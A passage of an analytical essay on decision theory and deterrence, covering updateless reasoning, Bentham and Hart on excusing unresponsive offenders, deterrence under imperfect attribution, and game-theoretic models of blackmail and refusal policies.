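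That is a good reason for a reader to become someone who pays, but it less clearly applies to an agent who first considers the question when Omega asks for the money. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that a loss which looks certain from an earlier standpoint is irrelevant to an agent who never occupied that standpoint. A threatener that considered its policy before the attack may have a reason to stick to it, but one that first considers the matter afterwards has no earlier plan to follow.

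Some defenders of causal decision theory add that its bad results are not its fault. In their view, the threatener that holds back gets −10 only because it had no button to press beforehand. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory along these lines in other cases, where agents who cannot bind themselves make a disastrous series of choices. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected. If so, the lack of a button is not enough to excuse the −10. It still doesn't follow that punishing is rational, since a fault in causal decision theory wouldn't show that a rival theory is correct.

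Defenders of the newer theories also question whether an agent acts in only one place. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a set of comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that an agent should identify with its decision procedure, which may be running in several places at once. If the target ran the threatener's procedure to make its forecast, the procedure was already affecting the target before the attack. This helps explain how deciding to punish could be linked to the target's refraining. But the target has attacked, so the threatener knows that either the target's forecast was wrong or it will not punish. Punishing now will not save the threatener from the attack in either case.

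A variation on Nesov's puzzle is harder for the critics to reject. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 however it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. People who consider what would have happened pay and end up $9,900 richer, while people who ignore it refuse and get nothing. The payers are better off in the actual world whichever way the coin lands, so nobody has to compare an actual loss with an imaginary gain. The critic who had complained of circularity found this version convincing.

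The symmetrical puzzle suggests that something is wrong with a rule of always ignoring worlds known not to be actual. But a punisher whose threat has failed is in a different position, because it ends at −13, while a non-punisher facing the same attack ends at −10. To justify punishment by appeal to the puzzle, one must also accept that a benefit in another world can make up for a loss in this one, which critics of punishment deny.

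*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, discusses the philosopher Richard Chappell's view that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it leads to are irrational. One commenter replied that timeless and updateless decision theory are meant for situations where others care only about what an agent would do, not why. That excludes Parfit's eccentric, who pays people for being irrational. A target deciding whether to attack doesn't care about the threatener's reasons, as long as it can tell whether the threatener would punish. But Lewis could accept this and still judge the punishment separately from the disposition.

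### Which beliefs should the policy rest on?

Someone who accepts the updateless view still has to decide which worlds to include and how likely they are. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduced a rival to Omega called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If the two are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 on average and paying only $2,475. Paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about 33%.

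Real threateners can also meet opponents who reward restraint in this way. A militant group may attack a government because it expects a harsh response to bring it recruits. Such a target is as bad for the threatener as one that predicts wrongly. Suppose every target predicts perfectly, but a proportion *q* of them attack only threateners who would punish, while the rest attack only those who would not. A punisher expects −13*q* and a non-punisher −10(1 − *q*), so punishing is the better policy only if *q* is below 10/23, or about 43%.

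The threatener may be badly mistaken about such proportions. An ordinary agent can correct itself as evidence comes in, but *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that an updateless agent faces a difficult choice between learning from evidence and keeping the strategic advantages of a fixed policy. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can respond to new information however its earlier self would have wanted. The post's author agreed, but added that the earlier self may not want its later acts to depend on the information, because others could exploit this.

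Suppose the threatener starts out confident that targets predict it correctly 95% of the time. It could adopt the rule "punish attacks, but stop if more than half of the first 20 targets attack". If targets turn out to predict no better than chance, the rule may save it from continuing to punish without deterring anyone. But targets who know the rule and can act together have a reason to attack early and accept some punishment to end the policy. The threatener can prevent this by punishing every attack whatever the record shows. If its original confidence was misplaced, though, it will keep losing 3 on each punishment.

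## Should punishment cover those who could never have been deterred?

A threatener that punishes every attack will sometimes punish a target that no threat could have influenced. The target may have been unable to understand the threat, may never have heard it, or may not have carried out the attack. Criminal courts face the same problem when a defendant was insane, mistaken or a small child. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about why the law should excuse such people, and part of their disagreement is about deterrence.

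### Bentham's useless punishments

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave one answer in *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He held that all punishment is in itself an evil, so a legislator should allow it only if it promises to prevent a greater one. Punishment is therefore wrong if the act did no harm, if punishing would do more harm than it prevents, or if something cheaper, such as instruction, would work as well. It is also wrong if it cannot prevent the harm, in which case Bentham called it "inefficacious". He listed six such cases:

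- The legislator made the rule only after the act.
- The rule existed, but nobody had made sure that the person knew about it.
- The person knew the rule, but it could not influence him because he was a small child, insane or drunk.
- He did not realise that he was breaking the rule, because he acted by accident or was mistaken about the circumstances.
- He was trying to escape something at least as bad as the punishment, such as a natural danger or another person's threat.
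- He had no control over his body, as when somebody else pushes his hand.

All of these people are unresponsive targets, although a larger punishment might deter someone acting under another person's threat. The earlier target that valued an attack at 12 would likewise have refrained if punishment had taken away 13 instead of 9.

Bentham's argument is narrower than the waste argument. He had no objection to punishing a thief who knew the law and stole anyway, because the punishment could still influence other people even though the theft was in the past. In a footnote, he called setting an example the most important purpose of punishment, since far more people are tempted to commit an offence than are ever tried for it. Yet in his list he considers only whether the rule could have influenced the offender himself.

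### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, called Bentham's theory the "economy of threats" and said it rests on a non sequitur. Even if threatening an insane person is useless, punishing him may not be, because it may help to deter others. If the law made no exceptions for insanity, accident or mistake, some people who now hope to pass themselves off as insane or mistaken might not risk committing a crime. Hart pointed out that defendants often make such pleas without any real basis, and sometimes succeed because the pleas are hard to disprove.

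*Philosophy of Law Fall 2019*, a set of Pomona College course notes on Hart, explains that punishing people for accidents could also make others more careful. A threat cannot influence someone at the moment his gun goes off by accident, but it might have persuaded him to unload the gun that morning. Some laws already work this way, such as Hart's example of a law against selling adulterated milk, under which a seller can be liable even if he took proper care and didn't know the milk was adulterated.

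*Distributive Principles of Criminal Law* suggests that punishing insane offenders would show sane ones how serious the system is. This argument is less convincing, because a sane person deciding whether to commit a crime wants to know what will happen to him if he does. If he already knows that he could not pass as insane, he learns little about that from the punishment of an insane person.

An unresponsive offender may also offend again, and prison can prevent this even if no threat can. Bentham called this effect "disablement", and economists call it incapacitation. Shavell (2015), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, notes that incapacitation can be worthwhile no matter how low the chance of catching an offender is, whereas deterrence may require a high chance. The running game leaves this benefit out. If punishing an unresponsive target prevented a second attack,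 the threatener would lose 13 by punishing and 20 by not punishing, so it would punish without any argument about threats.

Bentham had partly anticipated Hart. He conceded that courts could not in practice excuse every child or drunk completely, because it is hard to establish what state a person was in. But he thought that if a court could establish this without error, punishing them would plainly be wrong. Glanville Williams, a legal scholar whom Hart discusses, similarly defended exempting the insane. He argued that scientific tests can separate them from everyone else and that a sane criminal cannot get himself into their class, so exempting them does not weaken the threat for other people. Hart accepted that a system with excuses might be the most efficient way of maintaining the law, but he denied that it had to be.

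Hart did not want to punish the insane. He thought that excuses protect individuals from the claims of society, because they make legal punishment depend on people's choices and let people predict when it will happen. He would have kept excuses even if they led to more crime. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) similarly objects to justifying violence against one person by its effects on the behaviour of others, since this treats him merely as an example. These reasons for restraint are moral, so a threatener that cares only about its own payoff still has to work out whether exemptions would increase it.

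### How many targets must be responsive?

Suppose the threatener in the running example faces many targets. A share *q* of them are responsive, meaning that they know its policy and refrain from attacking if they expect punishment. The rest always attack. As before, an attack harms the threatener by *H* = 10, and punishing harms it by a further *c* = 3.

If the threatener never punishes, everyone attacks and it loses 10 per target. If it punishes every attacker, only the unresponsive targets attack, and it loses 13 on each of them. Its average payoff is then −13(1 − *q*), which is better than −10 if *q* is greater than 3/13, or about 0.23. In general, punishing everyone who attacks is better than never punishing if

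*q* > *c*/(*H* + *c*).

A threatener that could identify the unresponsive targets perfectly would do better still by sparing them and threatening only the rest.

| Share of targets that are responsive | Never punish | Punish every attacker | Spare the unresponsive |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | −10 | −11.7 | −9 |
| 30% | −10 | −9.1 | −7 |
| 50% | −10 | −6.5 | −5 |
| 70% | −10 | −3.9 | −3 |
| 90% | −10 | −1.3 | −1 |

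So punishing everyone can be worthwhile even if most targets are beyond influence, because in this example punishing harms the threatener much less than an attack does. If punishing meant a war in which the threatener lost a further 990, more than 99% of targets would have to be responsive, just as a target's forecast had to be over 99% accurate with the same loss.

If a policy of punishing every attacker works as intended, every responsive target refrains, so the threatener punishes only those it could not have deterred. An attack is then proof that the attacker was unresponsive. If the threatener spared attackers for that reason, it would have to spare all of them, and responsive targets who foresaw this would attack too. To keep deterring those targets, it can spare an attacker only on evidence other than the attack itself, such as a medical examination.

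An agent with good enough evidence would never have to punish anyone. *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1987) shows this for courts, in a model where sanctions such as imprisonment are costly to society. If courts had perfect information, the best system would deter everyone who could be deterred and never impose a sanction. Real courts have imperfect information, so they do impose some.

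None of this gives a causal decision theorist a reason to punish after an attack that nobody else will hear about. Hart was thinking of a public legal system, where future offenders can see what happens to present ones. With a single target, *q* is the threatener's probability that the target is responsive. The calculation then matters only to someone who thinks that the policy should determine the act.

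### What an exemption costs

In practice, some responsive targets will be able to pass as unresponsive. Suppose a share *f* of them can do so reliably. If the threatener exempts anyone who appears unresponsive, these targets attack without being afraid of punishment. The exemption saves the threatener the cost of punishing the genuinely unresponsive targets, which is (1 − *q*)*c* per target on average. But it also brings extra attacks, which cost *fqH*. Exempting people is therefore worthwhile if

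*f* < (1 − *q*)*c*/(*qH*).

If 70% of targets are responsive and a fraction *f* of those could fake being unresponsive, exempting unresponsive targets saves 0.9 per target and loses 7*f*, so the exemption is worthwhile only if *f* is below about 0.13. If one responsive target in five could fake it, the exemption would lose 1.4 and save only 0.9, and the threatener would do better to punish everyone.

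The limit is much lower when nearly everyone is responsive. If 90% of targets are responsive, the exemption stops being worthwhile once 1 in 30 of them can pass as unresponsive, because the threatener avoids punishing only a few genuinely unresponsive targets, while many others might pretend. If 50% are responsive, the exemption is worthwhile as long as no more than 30% of them can pass as unresponsive. If fewer than 23% are responsive, exempting the unresponsive is always better than punishing everyone, even if every responsive target can pretend.

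Bentham would have calculated this differently, since he also cared about the target's welfare. An attack gives the target 4, so it reduces total welfare by 6, while punishment takes 9 from the target and 3 from the threatener. If 70% of targets are responsive, the exemption would be worthwhile by his calculation unless about 86% of the responsive targets could fake insanity. Bentham and a selfish threatener could therefore agree about how often people fake insanity and still disagree about whether to excuse the insane.

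The threatener can discourage pretenders with an imperfect test. A target that attacks and passes the test with probability *r* has an expected payoff of 4*r* − 5(1 − *r*), which is positive only if *r* is above 5/9. A test that exposes half of all pretenders would therefore deter a target that cares only about its average payoff.

A test can also misclassify people who are unresponsive. Suppose again that 70% of targets are responsive, and that the threatener has two tests to choose from. The lenient test exempts every unresponsive target but also lets 10% of responsive targets attack without being punished, for a net gain of 0.2 per target. The strict test exempts only half of the unresponsive targets but lets only 2% of responsive targets attack unpunished, for a net gain of 0.31. The strict test is therefore better for the threatener, even though it punishes many targets who could not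 have acted otherwise.

The law seems to make a similar compromise. Hart observes that it is fairly easy to show that a defendant had no control over his muscles, somewhat harder to show that he didn't know the gun was loaded, and much harder to show that he lost his self-control. For the harder excuses, courts have to rely more on the defendant's own account, so they are more cautious about accepting them.

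### Becoming impossible to influence

An exemption also gives targets a reason to become unresponsive, or to appear so. In the running game, a responsive target that refrains gets 0, while an exempt one can attack and get 4. A target would therefore give up any amount below 4 to gain the exemption. If the threatener punishes every attacker, an unresponsive target gets −5, so a target does better by being responsive.

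A man who wants to assault his neighbour might get drunk first because he knows that the courts excuse drunks. By the time he hits the neighbour, no threat can deter him, so he fits Bentham's description. But a threat that covered people who drink for this purpose could have deterred him while he was sober. The threatener can remove the incentive to get drunk by exempting only people who did not bring their condition on themselves. It then has to find out how the condition came about, which may be harder than finding out whether someone was drunk.

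People can also exploit the exemption through others. If courts excuse anyone who acts under a serious threat, a gang has a reason to threaten its couriers. Punishing the courier may then be useless, but the gang leader chose freely and could have been deterred. Punishing him instead solves the problem only if the courts can find him.

Another remedy is to make the exemption unattractive. Suppose a defendant found to be insane must spend time in a secure hospital. If he loses more than 4 by going there, he gains nothing by pretending to be insane. If the threatener loses less than 3 by sending him there, the threatener also does better than by punishing him. The insane defendant still suffers, which would trouble Bentham, though he may lose less than he would in prison.

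Exempting governments that cannot be deterred would add to the advantage that Schelling saw in seeming too obstinate to heed a threat. A government that seems mad cannot be sent to hospital, but it will seem unable to respond to promises as well as threats, so others will have less reason to offer it anything for good behaviour. The case is harder when a target can respond to threats but has openly resolved not to, because it may have made that resolution in response to the threatener's policy.

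### The target who never heard the threat

Unlike a small child, someone who has not heard of a threat could be deterred if the threatener told him about it. Bentham therefore blamed such cases on the law's failure to use the means needed to inform everyone within its reach. Finkelstein treats notice as a logical condition of a justifiable deterrent threat, because a threat cannot work on people who have no clear idea of what will happen if they ignore it.

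Informing people of the policy may be better for the threatener than either punishing or exempting those who didn't know about it. Suppose 70% of targets know the policy and the other 30% would refrain from attacking if they knew it. The threatener loses 3.9 per target if it punishes everyone who attacks, and 3 if it exempts those who didn't know, even if it can identify them perfectly. If it announces the policy to everyone, nobody attacks, so announcing it is the best option as long as the loss from making the announcement is below 3 per target. The Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* could easily have done this by disclosing their doomsday device.

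If the threatener exempts those who have not heard the threat, targets will try not to hear it. They may leave letters unopened or tell their staff not to pass on bad news. Their ignorance is then genuine but self-inflicted, like the drunk man's condition. One solution is to exempt only those who could not have found out with reasonable effort. Targets then gain nothing by deliberately avoiding the news, and the threatener doesn't have to prove their intent.

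A rule made after the act can't be announced before it. For example, a revolutionary government might punish informers for what they did years earlier. Bentham put such laws first on his list of inefficacious punishments. With the payoffs of the running game, punishing informers does better than leaving them all alone only if more than 3 in 13 potential informers foresaw the punishment and were ready to refrain because of it.

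Giving warning of a punishment does not always make it acceptable. Finkelstein discusses the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who argued that people may threaten any harm to prevent a wrongful act, and may carry it out if they gave proper warning. Alexander accepted that this would let a town install a machine gun to fire at trespassers on the courthouse lawn, if it publicised the gun well enough. A threatener concerned only with its own payoff would worry about visitors who cannot read the warning sign and so cannot be deterred by it.

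### The target who did nothing

A threatener may also punish the wrong target. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky study this problem, motivated by cyberattacks, where it is often unclear who was responsible. In their model, a threatener faces several targets, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The threatener then receives a signal that may suggest an attack when there was none, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

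The United States made such a mistake in 1998, when it traced intrusions into its military networks to Abu Dhabi, initially blamed Iraq, and even sent a strike team. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Unlike the threatener in the running game, the threatener in this model benefits from retaliating against a guilty target and loses only if it retaliates against an innocent one. Baliga and colleagues assume this to set aside the usual doubts about whether anyone would carry out the threat, leaving the question of how sure the threatener must be that the target is guilty. If the benefit of retaliating is a quarter of the cost of hitting an innocent target, it retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure.

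A target attacks if its gain is greater than the expected harm from the additional retaliation that attacking brings. Punishment that would have come anyway does not count, as in Myerson's measure of deterrence. A country that expects to be blamed for other countries' attacks cannot avoid that blame by behaving well.

One target's aggression can therefore weaken the threat against the others. If a target becomes more aggressive, the threatener suspects it more after every apparent attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation when they attack, so they attack more often. This can happen even if the aggressive target is itself unresponsive to threats, doesn't cooperate with the others, and doesn't know that they benefit from the suspicion it attracts.

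In one of the paper's invented examples, Iran threatens to retaliate if Israel or Saudi Arabia attacks it. At first, Iran fails to notice a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it notices look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi attacks it notices. The other half are unmistakably Saudi. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that Israel is guilty, which is just enough for it to retaliate. Under this threat, Israel attacks in four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half.

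Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be sure who made any attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia now attacks at every opportunity. Since some of its attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence about Israeli-looking attacks falls below 75% as well, and it stops retaliating altogether. Both countries then attack whenever they can, because Iran has become better at detecting attacks but not at identifying who made them.

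Attackers sometimes encourage such confusion. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best country to imitate is an aggressive one whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the threatener will be especially ready to blame that country.

Baliga and colleagues find that the ability to commit to a retaliation policy helps the threatener. With the best commitment, no target attacks more often than it would without one, and each target faces at least as much retaliation as before after at least one signal. But the best commitment can involve less retaliation after other signals, so the threatener should not always commit to retaliating more after every suspicious event.

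In their example, a single target gets an opportunity to attack half the time. A weak signal is equally likely whether or not the target has attacked, while a strong signal is three times as likely after an attack. A threatener that cannot commit retaliates half the time after either signal, and the target attacks at every opportunity. The best commitment is to retaliate after three-quarters of the strong signals and ignore the weak ones. The target then attacks only in the half of its opportunities where it has a lot to gain.

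The weak signal has become less reliable because there are fewer attacks. When the target attacked at every opportunity, half of the weak signals were false alarms. Now three-quarters are, so retaliating after a weak signal would usually hurt a target that had done nothing. This is the paper's objection to Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence, as the case of the three teenagers showed, and it becomes weaker as retaliation deters more real attacks.

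The strong signal has also become less reliable, and half of the strong signals are now false alarms. The threatener's commitment sometimes requires it to retaliate when it is only 50% sure there was an attack, even though on that occasion it would want to be 80% sure. If it were free to reconsider, it would hold back, and the target would attack more often. This is the usual conflict between the best policy and the best act, except that here the threatener doesn't know whether there was an attack to punish.

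Baliga and colleagues also advise against concentrating retaliation on the most aggressive adversaries. They interpret the American cyber strategy of 2018, which focuses on Russia and China, as doing this. They would instead direct additional retaliation at the adversaries it is most likely to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because a slightly greater risk would change their minds. An adversary that would attack even if retaliation were certain is a poor candidate, as Bentham would have said.

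## Can the target defeat a threat by committing to refuse or to retaliate?

Targets can adopt policies too. Someone who fears extortion might resolve never to pay, or to retaliate against anyone who tries it, and extortionists who know this may stay away. But if one makes a threat anyway, the target must either abandon its policy or do something that leaves it worse off, much like a threatener whose threat has failed.

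### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a model of extortion that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. A baron and a countess have had an affair. The baron demands money and threatens to reveal the affair if she refuses, although the scandal would hurt him as much as her. The table gives his payoff first.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
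|---|---:|---:|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron acts after the countess has decided, so his tactic has to cover both of her choices. That gives him four possible tactics.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
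| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |

Each of them is trying to predict the other, so their reasoning could be circular. The baron avoids this by assuming that, whatever tactic he chooses, the countess will know it and make her best reply. On that assumption, blackmail is his best tactic. If she is certain to pay, it doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt him, and Armstrong imagines him vowing to burn down his own palace as well.

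The baron succeeds because the countess treats his tactic as fixed, while he treats her reply as something he can influence. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two people cannot both have it over each other. If the countess had it, she would compare her own policies and expect the baron to adapt. If she always paid, he would blackmail her and she would get −10. If she never paid, blackmailing her would bring him −100, so he would leave her alone and she would get 0. The payoffs are the same whichever of them has the vantage, so we cannot use them to decide who should give way. Dai ran into the same difficulty with the cheat and his victim.

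Someone else can also have this advantage over the baron. In Armstrong's story, the countess's brother, an archduke, threatens to shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her or reveals the affair. If the baron has to take this threat as given, he will keep silent. But if the archduke would rather not shoot anyone, his threat raises the same questions as the baron's.

In practice, the baron can't be certain that the countess will pay. Suppose he must reveal the affair if she refuses. If she pays with probability *p*, he expects 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. A one in ten chance of refusal is therefore enough to make blackmail a bad bet, so the countess can deter him without convincing him that she would never pay. If he also vows to burn down the palace, raising his loss to 1,000, blackmail is worthwhile only if she is more than 99% likely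 to pay.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a starker example called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it became public. She has written a program that she can't stop once it starts, and it will publish the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that he will pay. He receives a letter saying the program is running.

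The blackmailer will certainly carry out her threat if she isn't paid, because the program leaves her no choice. A causal decision theorist pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this. Before it arrived, the target would happily have paid to bind himself to refuse.

An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay without having committed to refuse beforehand. It compares what would happen if its decision procedure led it to pay with what would happen if the procedure led it to refuse. It loses $1,000 if it pays, whereas the blackmailer would never have started the program if the procedure led to refusal.

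With a perfect predictor, a refuser never actually gets the letter, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Someone who always pays loses $1,000. Someone who always refuses loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average. Their agent therefore refuses even when it holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If she made such mistakes more than 0.1% of the time, it would pay. (The article gives an error rate of 0.011% as an example in which the agent pays, but this appears to be a slip, since refusing would then lose only $110 on average.)

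### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz considers this advice insane. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but can be wrong, and the victim is certain that he will never be blackmailed again, so refusing won't discourage future demands. People who refuse may be less likely to receive such demands, but Schwarz doesn't see how that is relevant to someone who has already received one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

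*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who would refuse never get blackmailed. This doesn't answer Schwarz, because he stipulated that the blackmailer can make mistakes. A commenter on Schwarz's blog argued more carefully that refusers will sometimes suffer because of a mistake, but so much less often than payers receive demands that refusers still do better on average.

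Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who reason this way often do better on average. But he thinks it is fairer to judge a theory by how well it does in each decision problem, however the agent got into it, and by that test the payer does better. He admits he cannot prove his test is the right one. One reader of the LessWrong post quoted the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, who suspects that agreeing on a measure of success would be about as hard as agreeing on a decision theory.

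Functional decision theory may not recommend refusing in this case, where the small sum makes refusal look especially absurd. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing a demand for $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one in a million refusers for payers. Even an extremely reliable blackmailer could make that mistake more often, in which case both sides would say the victim should pay.

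They do disagree when the demand is $1,000 and the error rate is 0.09%. Before any letter arrives, a policy of refusing is worth $100 more than a policy of paying. Once the letter has arrived, refusing costs the target $999,000 more than paying. An updateless agent accepts that loss because refusing was the better policy beforehand, which Schwarz considers throwing money away.

### Changing what refusal costs

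Schwarz thinks a better way to design an agent that resists blackmail is to change what it cares about. A proud man, for example, might rather take the blackmailer down with him than submit, so refusing is rational for him under causal decision theory. The LessWrong post objects that this replaces the problem with an easier one, since the original victim did not have these desires. MacIntosh's proposal that a threatener should come to want revenge is open to the same objection. Still, someone deciding how to build an agent or bring up a child may be free to choose the easier problem.

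In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) argues that an agent with only a policy of refusal would do better to drop it once a blackmailer has made a demand. He imagines an agent that can make outcomes worse for itself but never better. It might build a robot that gives it a painful shock if it pays the blackmailer, or make a promise that it would be worse off for breaking.

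Suppose the countess attaches a penalty of 95 to paying. Paying then gives her −105 and refusing gives her −100, so she would refuse, and a baron who knows this will leave her alone. If he threatens her anyway, she can't remove the penalty. She could get herself to pay by attaching a large enough penalty to refusing, but she would then end up with −105 instead of −100, so she has no reason to do it and her policy is secure. But if a blackmailer ignores her policy, she can no longer get rid of him for 10.

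### Threateners who would threaten anyway

Refusal can deter only people who make threats because they expect the threats to work. Others make threats regardless, perhaps because they enjoy it, never think about how their victims will respond, or have already committed to making the threat.

Suppose many potential blackmailers have letters like the baron's, and a share *r* of them are responsive, meaning that they know the countess's policy and threaten her only if they expect to gain from it. If she always pays, they all threaten her and she loses 10 to each. If she always refuses, only the unresponsive ones threaten her, but she loses 100 each time. Her average loss per potential blackmailer is then 100(1 − *r*), which is less than 10 only if *r* is above 90%. In the running game, punishing every attacker was worthwhile if just over 23% of potential attackers were responsive. The threshold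 is much higher for the countess because refusing raises her loss from 10 to 100, while punishing raised the loss only from 10 to 13.

This calculation assumes that one payment does not lead to another demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people feel strongly about not giving in because giving in encourages others to try the same thing. Refusing leaves the countess 90 worse off than paying, so deterrence alone would justify it if it prevented more than nine later demands.

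Ideally, the countess would refuse responsive blackmailers, whose threats depend on her policy, and pay the rest. A comment on *Quantum suicide, decision theory and the multiverse* recommends this rule and adds that if someone blackmails you even though you would refuse, the threat evidently did not depend on your policy. But if she drew that conclusion from every demand, she would end up paying them all, and responsive blackmailers would soon notice. The threatener in the running game faced the same problem when it considered sparing everyone who attacked. A responsive blackmailer may also have threatened her because he misjudged her. She therefore needs evidence about him other than the threat itself.

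Blackmailers also have a reason to seem unresponsive. In a discussion of Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one reader pointed out that drivers swerve to avoid a boulder, so an extortionist wants to look as much like one as possible. Another noted that companies do something similar when they make customers deal with staff who have no authority to negotiate.

Samin argues that the right response depends on where the boulder came from. The driver should swerve if it came loose by itself, but not if someone set it rolling because he expected drivers to swerve. Likewise, the countess should refuse a messenger who can't negotiate if the baron chose him for that reason. Her refusal won't change what the messenger does, but the baron might have sent nobody if he had foreseen it. The rule is sensible if she knows whether someone sent the messenger. If she wrongly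 thinks someone did, she loses 100 by refusing when she could have lost 10.

Some demands that sound like threats are not threats in Schelling's sense. Another participant in the same discussion warned against ignoring a bank that says it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage. The bank would rather have the house than nothing, so it is giving a warning, and a policy of refusing would only lose you the house. A blackmailer who could sell the letters to a newspaper for a good price is also giving a warning.

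### Is it worth hitting back?

The baron loses 100 if the countess refuses, so refusal is enough to deter him if he is responsive. But a stranger who finds the letters might lose nothing by publishing them. If she refuses, he is no worse off than if he had never asked, so he may as well try. To deter him, she has to ensure that trying would leave him worse off.

Suppose she can retaliate in a way that hurts a stranger by 20 and herself by 5, and that the certainty of retaliation would deter a share *s* of strangers. Suppose also that a stranger hands over the letters when she pays him, so he can't publish them afterwards.

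| Her policy | Average payoff per stranger | With *s* = 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay | −10 | −10 |
| Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Pay, then retaliate | −15(1 − *s*) | −7.5 |
| Refuse and retaliate | −105(1 − *s*) | −52.5 |

Adding retaliation to a policy of refusing is worthwhile if it deters just 5% of strangers, because each one deterred saves the target 100, but adding it to a policy of paying is worthwhile only if it deters more than a third. Paying first and retaliating later always leaves her better off than refusing and retaliating, as long as the stranger really has given up the letters. If he has kept copies, he can use them to deter her from retaliating.

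If a stranger would have threatened her regardless, retaliating leaves her 5 worse off and does not undo anything he did. As with punishing unresponsive targets, retaliation makes sense only if it prevents later threats or is part of a policy that deters other strangers she cannot tell apart from him.

### Refusing only some of the time

The countess doesn't have to choose between always paying and always refusing. Samin's post discusses a solution from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, which starts with an ultimatum game over 10 units. A responder who thinks 5 each is fair could reject anything less. The proposer would then do best to offer 5. But if he has a different idea of fairness and offers 4, both get nothing.

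Yudkowsky's responder accepts this offer with a probability slightly below 5/6. A proposer who tries to keep 6 can then expect slightly less than 5, so he would do better to offer an equal split. The responder still gets 4 most of the time. More generally, if the proposer tries to keep any amount *x* above 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*x*.

| Proposer tries to keep | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average |
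|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 |

One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that an offer of 4 out of 10 has a 40% chance of acceptance. This also makes an equal split the proposer's best offer, but it wastes far more, since even an equal split would be rejected half the time.

The countess can use the same method. If she pays with a probability slightly below 10/11, the baron expects slightly less than 0 from blackmail, so he does better by keeping silent. If an unresponsive blackmailer threatens her anyway, she loses about 18 on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses. This policy is better than always paying if more than about 45% of blackmailers are responsive, while always refusing is better than always paying only if more than 90% are.

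She can choose the right probability only if she knows what the blackmailer stands to gain and lose. If he loses nothing by publishing the letters, any chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile, so she has to refuse outright or find a way to retaliate. Samin recommends outright refusal when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, but the target could lose a great deal by refusing if most threateners would have made their threats regardless.

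Drawing lots doesn't remove the original difficulty either. One time in 11, the countess draws the lot to refuse, and she must then accept a loss of 100 when she could still pay 10. If she would give in at that point, the baron can foresee it, and his threat is profitable again.

Repeated offers cause another problem. A proposer can first try to keep 9 and, if the responder refuses, offer an equal split. If she applies the rule to the first offer and accepts the second, he gets about 7.2 on average. Samin suggests rejecting early offers until the other side won't improve them, and only then deciding at random. But a reader replied that people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and a responder often can't tell this from a bargaining tactic.

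A more basic objection is that the threatener need not adapt to the target's policy. The baron could commit to revealing the affair unless the countess pays, whatever probability she has chosen, and expect her to adapt to him. Another commenter on the post observed that the threatener and the target face much the same decision about whether to let their policies depend on each other's.

### The commitment race

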